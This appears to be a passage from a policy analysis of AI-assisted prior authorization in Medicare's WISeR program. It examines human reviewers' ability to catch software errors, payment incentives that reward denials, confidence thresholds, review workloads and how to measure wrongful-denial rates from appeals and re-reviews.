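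If reviewers overturn 60 of 100 wrong denials planted as a test, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Comparing catch rates across screen designs would show which design works best for the payer's own staff and services. Measuring the software's error rate, rather than the reviewers' performance, requires a blind re-review of real decisions.

Planting cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In the signal-detection example, 20 of 1,000 proposed denials were wrong and the physician caught 17% of them. Adding 89 planted errors would raise the share of wrong proposals to 10% and the catch rate to 46%. The physician would then catch about nine of the 20 real wrongful denials instead of three or four, but would also have to read 9% more files and would overturn about 18 correct denials, up from one or two.

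The results depend on which errors are planted in the test files. If every planted error is a missing page of therapy notes, reviewers will learn to look for that page, and the catch rate will overstate how well they detect other mistakes. Payers should base new files on errors found in appeals and audits, and update them when the software changes. They also need to keep the files out of their official statistics and make sure the extra work doesn't delay real patients.

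### Can people do the job the rules give them?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, doubts that better screens would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that they legitimize flawed algorithms because people can't perform the oversight expected of them. An agency that would hesitate to let software decide alone feels safe once a person has to sign off, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person if something goes wrong.

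The argument applies directly to WISeR. CMS requires clinician review in this program but has published no evidence that the clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty using the example of a system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If each case is a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the doctor will be right and the system wrong 8 times, and the reverse 18 times. A doctor who overrides the system at every disagreement fixes 8 mistakes and introduces 18. To improve on the system, the doctor has to recognize when to trust their own judgment over the system's, and the system's greater accuracy makes that harder.

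Prior authorization partly avoids this problem because the clinician reviews only proposed denials and can only change them to approvals. Correct overrides get patients care they qualified for, and mistaken ones make the payer cover injections it could have refused. Clinicians could therefore make the decisions less accurate overall and still protect patients, although the payer would have to accept the cost.

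The evidence that people can't do the job is also less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators did identify machines' errors, and describes the research as mixed. It treats effectiveness as dependent on conditions an organization can influence. The European Union's data protection supervisor takes a similar view in EDPS (2025). That paper rejects the assumption that operators will automatically know what to do, be able to do it and have the right intentions, and it recommends organizational measures, including fair working conditions.

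Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues kept their correct answer in nearly two-thirds of the decisions where the model was wrong. A safeguard that catches two-thirds of wrongful denials would be well worth having, but a payer that called it a guarantee would mislead people.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency adopted the algorithm. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar argument, criticizing the EU's AI Act for assuming that human oversight will be effective. Under a rule like Green's, CMS could not add cancer treatment to WISeR until it had published how many wrongful denials, planted to test each company's clinicians, those clinicians had caught.

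## How payment affects the decision to deny

A clinician who recognizes a wrongful denial may work for a company that loses money when the denial is reversed. According to a CMS fact sheet, the companies in WISeR earn a share of the savings and also employ the clinicians who review proposed denials.

Pay can affect decisions even if everyone is honest, because many files are unclear. A visit note may say that the patient "continued exercises at home" without giving dates, and physicians could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as four weeks of therapy. An employer that gains from denials can train its reviewers to treat such notes as insufficient, or give them too little time to look for a better one. A signed denial is therefore weaker evidence that the patient didn't qualify if the reviewer's employer profits from denials.

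### What each employer gains

A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed monthly amount for each member, so if a reviewer denies a $5,000 procedure, the insurer keeps roughly $5,000. But it may have to pay more later if the untreated patient gets worse, and unhappy members can leave. Federal law also requires these plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, which limits the total profit from denials.

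The regional contractors that process traditional Medicare's claims gain nothing directly by approving or denying them. GAO explains that CMS reimburses the contractors for the cost of reviewing a claim before payment. They therefore have little reason to deny a patient who qualifies, but also little reason to keep costs down or look hard for waste. Medicare's Recovery Auditors do keep a share of the overpayments they find, but they examine claims that Medicare has already paid, so the patient has already been treated.

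A WISeR company gains less from denying the $5,000 procedure than an insurer would, because it earns only a share of the savings. But it collects no premiums, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the companies "will only be compensated if they reduce wasteful, inappropriate care". A company that approved every request, as Innovaccer planned to do in Ohio, would have expenses but no income from the program.

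The doctor who orders the procedure has the opposite incentive. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticizes WISeR but acknowledges the argument behind it, that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too many. This is a good reason to have someone else check the request, preferably someone with no financial stake in the decision.

### How CMS calculates a WISeR payment

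CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation, although each company's agreement with CMS takes precedence if the two conflict.

CMS starts with a regional benchmark, which is the average amount Medicare paid in that state when a patient received the service. CMS normally uses claims from the previous 12 months, adjusts them to current prices and leaves out the patient's share of the bill. The benchmark usually includes other items billed for the same visit, so a company that denies an injection also gets credit for those items. The benchmark doesn't subtract what Medicare spends on any treatment the patient gets instead.

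If a change in policy makes the old claims misleading, CMS can temporarily use only claims from after the change. This matters for skin substitutes, whose price CMS cut on the day the trial began. If the benchmark had been based on the old prices, CMS would have paid companies for savings that came from the price cut.

CMS then applies a discount for denials that would have happened anyway. The discount equals the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. With a hypothetical benchmark of $5,000 and a discount of 3%, $4,850 remains. The company's payment rate is 25% for every service and state, so its payment would be $1,212.50.

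Finally, CMS adjusts the payment based on a quarterly quality score, which covers the accuracy and timeliness of the company's decisions, among other measures. A company that earns at least 85% of the available points receives the full payment. A score of 60% to 84% reduces the payment to 95%, or about $1,152 in this example, and a lower score reduces it to 90%, or about $1,091.

A company normally earns this payment only on the first denial of a request. If the doctor resubmits the request twice within 120 days and the company denies it both times, the company still receives only one payment. If the company approves a resubmission sent within those 120 days, it receives nothing. If Medicare later pays the claim because of a successful appeal, CMS cancels the company's payment or takes it back, usually by deducting it from the next one.

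CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of each quarter before settling the payments, so it can count the resubmissions. It may advance half the projected amount, without the quality adjustment.

These rules leave some gaps. As the guide is written, a company keeps its payment if the doctor resubmits the request on day 130 and the company approves it. If the company denies it again, it can earn a second payment. A request from a different doctor also counts as new, so the company keeps its first payment if the patient switches doctors and gets approved. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a shorter summary, describes the rule more simply as one payment per patient for each service.

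A denial for inadequate paperwork also appears to pay as much as one on medical grounds, as long as the request contains the few details CMS needs to calculate the payment. The repayment rule protects few patients, because a patient who gives up on the treatment after the denial can't file the formal appeal that would trigger repayment.

### What a wrongful denial earns

The financial incentive depends mostly on how often someone gets a wrongful denial reversed. Suppose a company earns 15% of the price of a $5,000 service, a smaller share than WISeR pays. Ignoring the discount, it earns $750 from a denial that stands. If doctors get 10% of wrongful denials reversed, the company can expect to earn $675 from each wrongful denial. If they get 80% reversed, it can expect $150.

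The table adds the effects of a lower quality score and review costs, and repeats the calculation for WISeR's 25% share. It assumes that a clinician's review of a proposed denial costs the company $100, that every reversal takes one resubmission costing another $100, and that approving the request at the start costs almost nothing. The numbers are hypothetical except for the 25% share and the quality reductions.

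| Expected earnings per wrongful denial | 15% share, 10% reversed | 15% share, 80% reversed | 25% share, 10% reversed | 25% share, 80% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review costs | $675 | $150 | $1,125 | $250 |
| With a 5% quality reduction | $641 | $143 | $1,069 | $238 |
| With a 10% quality reduction | $608 | $135 | $1,013 | $225 |
| Full quality score, after review costs | $565 | −$30 | $1,015 | $70 |

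The quality reduction alone can't make a wrongful denial unprofitable, since the company always keeps at least 90% of the payment. But the reduction applies to every payment in the quarter, so it can be expensive. Suppose a company with a 15% share issues 10,000 correct denials that are worth $7.5 million in payments and that nobody overturns. If wrongful denials push it from the top quality band to the lowest, it loses $750,000 on the correct ones. If 10% of the wrongful denials are reversed, the company would need about 1,235 of them to make up the loss.

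This deters a company from issuing a few hundred wrongful denials if they would lower its score that far, but not from issuing several thousand, because additional wrongful denials don't reduce its rate once it is in the lowest band. A company might also issue some wrongful denials and stay in the top band. If accuracy counted for 40 of 100 points, a company could lose 15 of those 40 and still receive full payment, provided it did well on everything else.

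Resubmission costs are a stronger deterrent, but only when doctors persist. If doctors get 10% of wrongful denials reversed, resubmissions cost the company an average of $10 per denial. If they get 80% reversed after two attempts each, the average is $160, which would exceed the $150 payment at a 15% share even without counting the cost of the first review.

The incentive to deny also depends on the price of the service. If Medicare's benchmark for an injection were $300, a denial would earn a WISeR company at most $75, less than the $100 cost of the review. The company would lose money on denials and might prefer to let software approve these requests. But if a physician could sign the denial in seconds at a cost of $5, the company would keep up to $70. Cigna's bulk denials made financial sense for the same reason. Paying companies a share of the savings therefore rewards superficial review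 most clearly for inexpensive services, while for expensive ones a denial can be profitable even after a careful review.

### The case for WISeR's design and the case against it

CMS argues that the payment method rewards getting the first answer right. A company that wrongly denies a request pays for every resubmission and any call with the patient's doctor, and it receives nothing if it eventually approves the request. Repeated denials don't earn it more money within the 120 days. Mistakes found in audits also lower its quality score.

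The argument is sound for patients whose doctors resubmit or appeal denied requests. Resubmitting a request is easier than filing a formal appeal, so reversals may be much more common in WISeR than appeals are in Medicare Advantage. Paying by results also gives companies a reason to look for waste that contractors reimbursed for their costs might ignore.

Critics respond that many patients and doctors give up. According to GAO, the American Medical Association told CMS that paying companies by the volume of care they deny creates a "clear risk" that patients will be refused necessary treatment. EFF points out that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. GAO concluded that the companies' pay could affect their decisions but that the actual effect was unclear.

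CMS's other sanctions could matter more than the quality score. Ending an agreement early would cost a company its income from the rest of the program. The enforcement described publicly so far has mostly concerned delays. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix's corrective action plan because the company had missed 72-hour deadlines. According to Hanson, CMS also warned Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines for fixing the Ohio portal.

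CMS also planned to require companies to adopt conflict-of-interest policies and to bar them from selling doctors anything in exchange for an affirmation. These rules cover outside interests and side deals, but not the payment formula, which creates the incentive to deny.

### Data that would settle the disagreement

The most important missing number is the share of wrongful denials that are reversed. Under the cost assumptions in the table, wrongful denials of a $5,000 service make money for the company at WISeR's 25% rate unless at least 85% of them are reversed. At a 15% rate, the threshold is about 76%. Real thresholds would differ by service, and CMS could calculate them from the benchmarks and the companies' review costs.

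CMS could not measure wrongful denials from the success rate of challenges alone. If doctors contest 10% of wrongful denials and win 80% of those cases, only 8% of all wrongful denials are reversed. CMS would also need a blind re-review of a sample of uncontested denials, in addition to the resubmissions and reversals that companies report.

Even if companies profit from wrongful denials, they may not issue more of them as a result. One test would be to compare wrongful-denial rates for expensive and inexpensive services at the same company. A higher rate for expensive services would support the critics, although it could also arise because those cases are harder to judge. A better test would be to pay each company a flat fee for some requests, chosen at random, and the usual share for the rest. If independent clinicians found the same rate of wrongful denials in both groups, that would be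 good evidence for CMS's position, as long as reviewers didn't know which payment method applied to each request.

### Changing who pays and who decides

A flat fee for each completed request is the simplest way to remove the reward for denial. If a company handles 10,000 requests and earns $1,250 on each of 2,000 denials, it makes $2.5 million. CMS could pay it the same amount by offering $250 per request. The company would then have a reason to approve almost everything with software, since a denial requires a clinician's time. Patients would face fewer wrongful denials, but Medicare would probably pay for more care that didn't meet its rules, so CMS would need to audit approvals as well as denials.

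Penalizing companies for each wrongful denial found by audit would keep their incentive to look for waste, but the penalties would have to be large. If a wrongful denial earns a company $1,125 on average and auditors check 5% of denials, the penalty for each one found must exceed $22,500 to make wrongful denials unprofitable. Alternatively, if auditors find that 10% of a random sample of denials were wrong, CMS could take back 10% of the company's payments for all its denials. That would remove most of the gain without such large individual penalties, though companies would dispute the unclear cases. Penalizing only wrongful denials would also encourage companies to approve doubtful requests.

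It would address the conflict more directly if a separate body employed the reviewers. The company's software could approve requests or refer them to clinicians at Medicare's regional contractors, who would make any denials. GAO notes that WISeR took authority over these decisions away from those contractors, so this would partly restore the earlier arrangement. At a hypothetical $100 per review, reviewing the more than 20,000 denials that two companies issued in the first three months would have cost at least $2 million. The handoff could also add delay, and the clinicians might still defer to the company's summary or recommendation. If the company still earned a share of the savings, it would have a reason to make its recommendations one-sided.

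Public reporting is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to combine with the others. CMS could publish each company's payments, accuracy scores, resubmissions and reversals by service. Publishing denial rates alone would be less useful and could even attract business to companies with high rates, because these companies also sell to insurers, some of which may want more denials. Publishing the rate of wrongful denials would make it harder for a company to present a high denial rate as a success.

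A flat fee seems the best default while the error rates remain unknown. It removes the reward for wrongful denials without requiring CMS to find each one, and Medicare, rather than patients waiting for care, would bear the main cost of wrongly approved requests.

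## How the review workload changes as the software improves

A company that earns a flat fee per request keeps more of it if its staff spend fewer hours on review. Better software reduces those hours by approving more requests without human review. But the hours usually fall more slowly than the number of cases staff review, because the software takes over the easy cases first.

### The workload formula

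People have to decide the requests that the software doesn't approve, and they should check a sample of the ones it does. The monthly workload is therefore:

hours = (cases not automatically approved × minutes per case + audited approvals × minutes per audit) ÷ 60

In the hypothetical example below, a payer receives 10,000 requests a month and audits 2% of its automatic approvals. An audit takes as long as a manual case.

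| | 60% approved automatically | 85% approved automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Manual cases | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Audited approvals | 120 | 170 |
| Minutes per case or audit | 12 | 20 |
| Hours on manual cases | 800 | 500 |
| Hours on audits | 24 | 57 |
| Total hours | 824 | 557 |

Manual cases fall by 62.5%, but hours fall by only about a third because the 2,500 cases the software took over had needed only about seven minutes each. Without them, the average time per manual case rises from 12 minutes to 20. If the payer cut its staff by 62.5% to match the caseload, it would have 309 staff hours for 557 hours of work, and reviewers would have about 11 minutes per case instead of the average 20 they need.

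Prior-authorization cases vary widely in how many clinical criteria they involve. The simulated reviews in *CHI-Bench* (Chen et al., 2026) have between 0 and 50, with an average of 9.2. Cases with no criteria only need routing to the right place, while those with the most involve surgical policies that run to many pages.

Denials also limit how far the workload can fall, since medical-necessity denials still need a clinician. KFF found that the 2025 denial rate for standard requests was 12% in Medicare Advantage and 18% among the largest marketplace insurers. At 12%, the payer in the example would deny 1,200 requests a month however good its software was. Those denials would make up 30% of manual cases at 60% automation and 80% at 85% automation. At 18%, the payer couldn't reach 85% automation without approving some requests it now denies.

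The physicians' work therefore hardly shrinks, and most of the saving is in the work of the nurses and clerks who used to handle the approvals. The physicians' files also become more alike. If four out of five end in denial, a physician may come to expect denial and miss the one that should be approved.

### The confidence threshold

Many systems give each request a confidence score, an estimate of how likely approval is to be correct. The software approves requests that score above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Raising the threshold means fewer automatic approvals and usually fewer errors among them.

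*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measures this trade-off on a task outside insurance. A language model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, and zero among the top 35%. The 20% of answers with the lowest confidence contained 64 errors, a rate of about 26%.

A payer should therefore check the error rate among the cases it is about to automate, since that rate can be much higher than the average for all automatic approvals. Suppose the payer in the example reaches 85% automation by lowering its threshold, and the error rate among automatic approvals rises from 1% to 2%. Wrongful approvals rise from 60 to 170 a month. The extra 110 all come from the 2,500 newly automated cases, so the error rate among those cases is 4.4%. Better software might have reached 85%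 automation with the overall error rate still at 1%.

Lowering the threshold saves 267 hours of labor, worth $26,700 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. If the service costs $5,000, the 110 extra wrongful approvals cost $550,000. Reviewers would have made some of the same mistakes, but catching even one in ten would have prevented $55,000 in losses, more than the labor savings. For a $200 back brace, the extra approvals would cost at most $22,000, less than the labor savings. The threshold should therefore depend on the service, including its risks to the patient.

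A very high threshold can also increase errors. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when AI agents are ready for use in companies, evaluates the software and its human reviewers as one system. Suppose a payer raises its threshold so that 5,000 cases need review instead of 4,000, but hires no more reviewers. Reviewers then have less than 10 minutes per case instead of 12. If their error rate rises from 5% to 7%, they make 350 mistakes instead of 200. The higher threshold can't offset those 150 extra mistakes, because the software was making only 60.

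The workload also depends on the quality of the confidence score. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that classifies cancer patients' treatment histories and bases its confidence on how consistently physicians decided similar cases. In a simulation, reducing the remaining error rate to 5% took 28% less review with this score than with the language model's own stated confidence, and 46% less than with cases chosen at random.

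A threshold is useful only if higher scores go with fewer errors. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never reduces accuracy if decisions within any range of scores are, on average, no more accurate than those above that range. In Doku's tests, this condition held well when the uncertainty came from missing data but often failed when circumstances changed over time. Under such changes, confidence based on the amount of past data worked no better on movie ratings than abstaining at random.

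For a payer, the equivalent danger is a change in coverage policy. If the policy began to require six weeks of physical therapy instead of four, a model trained on thousands of older approvals might still approve patients who had completed only five. Raising the score threshold might not help, because those requests could have some of the highest scores.

Sending a case to a person can also affect that person's judgment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. When they knew it had abstained, they made significantly more false-negative errors, missing something that was present. An insurance reviewer who knows the software declined to approve a request might similarly miss evidence in the patient's favor, although the study didn't test this.

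### Why early deployment can take more labor

A new system can require more work than the process it replaces. Suppose reviewing all 10,000 requests by hand took 1,300 hours, with five minutes for each of the 6,000 easiest requests and 12 minutes for each of the other 4,000. At first, the payer lets the software approve only 2,000 of the easiest requests, which saves 167 hours.

Since nobody knows the error rate yet, the payer audits half of those approvals, which takes 83 hours. A second clinician also reviews half of its 1,200 denials without seeing the first decision, which takes another 200 hours at 20 minutes each. The total is about 1,417 hours, or 9% more than without the software, not counting staff training, misread faxes and calls from doctors' offices. A payer that budgets for an immediate saving will be short of staff when the workload is highest, which makes backlogs like those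 in WISeR more likely.

Most of this extra labor is used to measure the error rate, so the payer can reduce the labor if the rate is low. The comparison is less favorable in traditional Medicare, because most of the review in WISeR is new work regardless of how much is automated.

### What can cancel the saving

The remaining cases may take even longer than the payer expected. In the 85% example, the saving disappears if each remaining case takes about 30 minutes instead of 20. These cases may also need reviewers who are harder to find. Only 16% of physicians who take part in peer-to-peer calls told the American Medical Association (AMA) that the insurer's representative often or always had the right qualifications.

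Cheaper review could also lead payers to require authorization for more services. When CMS chose services for WISeR, one criterion was that a service should cost more than reviewing a request for it. A $60 service would not meet this criterion if a review cost $100, but it would if software cut that cost to $5. WISeR itself expanded prior authorization, and CMS justified the expansion partly by the new technology.

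Private insurers, by contrast, have so far reported a decrease in prior authorizations. In April they announced an 11% cut, or 6.5 million fewer authorizations, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026). These are the insurers' own figures, and some insurers declined to sign an update to the industry's pledge, according to Sausser and Rayasam's *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026).

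The reduction probably saves insurers little review time. They mostly stopped requiring prior authorization for services with clear guidelines and consistent use, and software can approve those requests most easily. If the payer in the example dropped 1,100 such requests, it would save 22 audits, or about seven hours a month. Doctors' offices, however, would have 1,100 fewer requests to prepare.

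AI also makes requests easier to write. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three language models write 135 letters for fictional patients. The clinical content was strong, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. But the letters often lacked billing codes or didn't state how long the authorization should last, so a payer might have to ask for the missing details. Newer models may do better. Other researchers are testing agents that fill in and submit the forms, including one for genetic sequencing requests (*AutoOnboarder*, 2026).

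Michael Chernew, a health policy professor at Harvard, argues that making requests easier could increase low-value care, because the trouble of applying now discourages some of it. "The secret of prior auth might be the ordeal of prior auth", he said, according to HFMA's *Panel* (2026). If he is right, requests will increase as software makes them easier, and more of them won't meet the criteria. But the ordeal also discourages patients who qualify, so some of the additional requests would be for care they should have received all along.

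Appeals would probably increase as well, since a language model can draft one in seconds, and a clinician may need most of an hour to decide each one. Software updates also add work, because a new version may make different mistakes and the payer has to check it against a fresh sample of cases. The routine 2% audit may be too small for that.

The table shows how these changes would affect the 85% example. The sizes of the changes are hypothetical.

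| Change | Hours a month | Compared with 824 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 557 | −32% |
| Cases and audits take 25 minutes instead of 20 | 696 | −16% |
| Requests rise by 20%, with the same mix of cases | 668 | −19% |
| 180 more appeals, at 45 minutes each | 692 | −16% |
| A monthly software update, with 300 cases to check | 657 | −20% |
| All four | 1,095 | +33% |

No single change here cancels the saving, but together they outweigh it. A rise in requests would have to reach 48% to cancel the saving on its own.

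### What insurers have reported

Two figures from 2022 still circulate, partly because CMS cited them when it announced WISeR. One is the 88% real-time figure for hip and knee requests, which the Massachusetts insurer itself published from a pilot.

In *AI ushers in next-gen prior authorization in healthcare*, Al-Haque, Khanna and colleagues (2022) at the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual tasks in prior authorization, such as searching records and copying information between systems. Even if software did 75% of the tasks in every case, a person could still have to decide every case. They expected automation to free mainly nurses and clerical staff, and suggested moving them to work such as scheduling follow-up appointments.

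Aetna processes 83% of prior authorizations in real time, according to CVS Health's *Aetna announces progress on industry leading efforts to simplify prior authorization* (2026). UnitedHealthcare's chief executive said that nearly 95% of its requests arrive electronically and that it processes about half of those in real time, according to Myshko's *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization* (2026). UnitedHealthcare therefore processes about 47% of all its requests electronically and in real time.

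Different definitions may explain part of the gap between the two companies. A real-time answer could be an approval or a notice that the service doesn't need authorization. Neither announcement includes an error rate or the hours staff spend on review.

Fortune (2025) reported that Humana pledged to decide at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day by January 2026, up from just above 85% for outpatient procedures. This target measures speed, and a payer could meet it without AI by employing enough nurses.

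The industry has pledged to give at least 80% of approvals in real time by 2027, according to NAIC's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026). If insurers deny 12% of requests, 80% of approvals is about 70% of all requests. The pledge assumes that the doctor sends the request electronically with all the necessary documents.

Some reported reductions in prior authorization volume are probably mistakes. Myshko writes that Cigna and UnitedHealthcare expect to cut their volume by more than 70% by the end of 2026. But Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare, Aetna, Cigna tout progress to standardize prior authorization* reports that Cigna expects to standardize more than 70% of its volume. Standardizing requests means using common electronic requirements for them, which doesn't remove the need to submit them.

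### The burden on doctors and patients

The formula counts only the time of the payer's staff. An automatic approval may take them no time, but the doctor's office still has to find the therapy notes and send the request.

Surveys suggest that doctors have seen little relief. In the AMA's 2025 survey, 1,000 physicians reported an average of 40 requests and 13 hours of physician and staff time per week, or nearly 20 minutes per request. Healio's *AMA* (2024) gives averages of 43 requests and 12 hours from an earlier survey, or about 17 minutes per request. The share of physicians with staff who work only on prior authorization rose from 35% to 40%. The differences are small, the estimates are self-reported, and the AMA campaigns against prior authorization, but the surveys show no sign of a large reduction in workload.

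Hospitals report a similar trend. In September 2025, the American Hospital Association wrote that 95% of hospitals were spending more staff time on prior authorization than a year earlier, according to Becker's *Insurers' prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*. In Washington State, hospitals added staff and hours to cope with WISeR, according to the office of Senator Maria Cantwell. Only the employee who had submitted a request could follow it in Virtix's portal, so requests stalled whenever that person was out. Both accounts come from critics of prior authorization, and neither gives the number of extra hours.

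Better connections between computer systems could help doctors more than better decisions by the payer's software. CAQH (2026), an organization that tracks administrative work in health care, estimates that a doctor's office saves 15 minutes on each request it sends electronically in the standard format instead of by fax, email or mail. An office that faxes 40 requests a week would save 10 hours a week by switching. The share of prior authorizations that are fully electronic rose from 31% to 40% between CAQH's 2023 and 2025 reports (CAQH, 2025), so most are still not fully electronic.

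Exempting reliable doctors from prior authorization saves them even more time. CMS is exploring an exemption in WISeR for doctors who get at least 90% of their requests affirmed, and Humana planned a similar national program for 2026. KFF points out that such exemptions can lower an insurer's approval rate, because the doctors who still have to submit requests are denied more often. The payer would have fewer requests to review, but they would be harder on average, so its review hours might barely change.

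The main burden on patients is waiting. In the AMA survey, 95% of physicians said prior authorization delays necessary care, and 79% said it leads some patients to abandon treatment. A payer could halve its review hours without improving either figure if the patients who now wait longest still have to wait for a human reviewer.

### Whether heavy review defeats the purpose

An insurer could rightly object that automation is pointless if a person must confirm each approval before it goes out. The payer in the example would again need about the original 1,300 hours, and every patient would again have to wait for a reviewer.

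Reviewing the referred cases more carefully adds hours without delaying automatic approvals. If the payer at 85% automation spent 40 minutes on each of its 1,500 manual cases instead of 20, its total would rise from 557 hours to 1,057. That would erase all the time saved since 60% automation, but 8,500 patients would still get their approvals at once. Auditing 10% of automatic approvals instead of 2% would add 227 hours, but it needn't delay anyone, since audits can take place after approval.

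Faster approvals therefore preserve most of the benefit for patients, though not for the payer's budget. The benefit to patients may be modest, because insurers' median response time was already about one day in 2025, and an instant answer makes little difference to someone whose procedure is three weeks away.

The patients with the most to gain are those who qualify but whose requests the software can't approve. If the payer denies 1,200 of its 1,500 manual cases, 300 patients a month are in this group. Whether they benefit depends on how the payer uses the hours it saves. If it keeps the staff it had at 60% automation, it can spend about 10 more minutes on every manual case, or answer those cases sooner. If it cuts staff instead, these patients will wait as long as before.

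## How to find out how often the system is wrong

A payer's routine records don't contain the system's error rate. To measure it, someone has to decide a sample of cases again and compare the new decisions with the system's. Many insurers don't document the accuracy of the models they use, according to Mello and colleagues.

### Why there is no answer key

Deciding a case again doesn't always give a clear right answer, because the criteria leave room for judgment. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. A Medicare Advantage plan refused to cover a chest CT scan because its own criteria required an X-ray first. A panel of physicians judged the scan necessary to rule out an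 aneurysm, and under Medicare's national policy, no general rule requires other tests before a CT scan. But CMS officials said plans could add criteria that were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's. The inspector general could not tell whether CMS would consider the denial improper.

The limits that took effect in 2024 leave plans less room to add criteria, but people can still disagree about whether Medicare's own criteria are complete.

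The payer's file may also be incomplete, as when the doctor's office never sends the therapist's notes. Auditors can use the file to judge whether the payer decided correctly given the information it had, but they also need the doctor's records to learn whether the patient qualified.

Clinicians also disagree with one another. There seem to be no published figures on agreement between insurance reviewers, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks in which clinicians judge cases. Researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

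kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each approve 90% of requests at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two reviewers with the same approval rates agree on 90%, their kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Reviewers tend to agree more when the record states a fact than when they have to interpret what it says. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two physicians read the records of patients whose home readings had triggered alerts. Their kappa was 0.96 on whether the patient's clinician had acted, but 0.45 on the reasons for leaving treatment unchanged. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of diabetic foot ulcers, five experts agreed unanimously on the risk category in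 all 20 cases but on referral in only 11. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases for harm from medical care, and the median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26.

Reviewers can presumably tell whether a chart records four weeks of physical therapy more easily than they can tell whether treatment harmed a patient. But judging whether the patient's pain is severe enough for surgery may be no easier than judging harm.

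Counting every disagreement with a clinician as a software error can make good software look bad. Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of cases and the clinician who checks it is wrong in 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 5.9% of cases, mostly because of the clinician's mistakes. If two such clinicians decide each case separately and a third settles their disagreements, the software's apparent error rate falls to about 1.7%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

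### What appeals leave out

The most widely available figures come from appeals. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and that insurers overturned 80.7% of those in full or in part. Insurers therefore overturned about 9.3% of all denials, and 88.5% were never appealed.

The 80.7% overturn rate among appealed denials would apply to all denials only if people appealed at random, but they presumably appeal more often when they expect to win. The 9.3% of all denials that were overturned would be the error rate only if every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was right. KFF points out that a reversal may instead mean that the first request lacked a required document.

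For example, suppose that 40 of the 93 reversals depended on new documents, so the other 53 original denials were wrong. Suppose also that the insurer was right to uphold the other 22 appealed denials. If none of the 885 unappealed denials were wrong, the error rate would be 5.3%. If 5% of them were wrong, it would be about 9.7%, and if 30% were wrong, it would be about 32%. The appeal statistics would be the same in all three cases.

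Overturn rates also depend on how the appeal works. In KFF's 2025 figures from the largest insurers, the rates were 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace. Medicare Advantage plans may look harder at appeals because the denials they uphold automatically go to independent review. In traditional Medicare, only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. The fall in Medicare Advantage's rate from 80.7% to 67% is not good evidence of improvement, because the 2025 figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2024.

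Overturn rates vary even more between services. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies overturned 95% of those. They overturned 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests* reports that the companies overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals.

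If a company reverses nearly every denial that someone appeals, its first reviews were poor, unless most of those appeals included new documents. The inspector general concluded that plans had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. Even a 95% overturn rate doesn't measure how many of those unappealed denials were wrong.

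A payer can't use appeal reversals to calculate how often the software is wrong, but it can use them to find particular faults. For example, if reversals of spinal injection denials double in the month after a software update, the payer should look at the update.

### The inspector general's re-review

For its 2022 report, HHS OIG collected all the prior-authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies issued in the first week of June 2019. It drew a random sample of 250, of which 247 were eligible for the study.

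Medical coding experts first checked whether each request met the coverage rules that the plan had cited. If the answer depended on medical necessity, a physician chosen for their specialty read the records. When that physician thought the service was necessary, or wanted advice, three physicians discussed the case until they agreed. If they found the service necessary, a coding expert checked whether the request also met Medicare's other rules.

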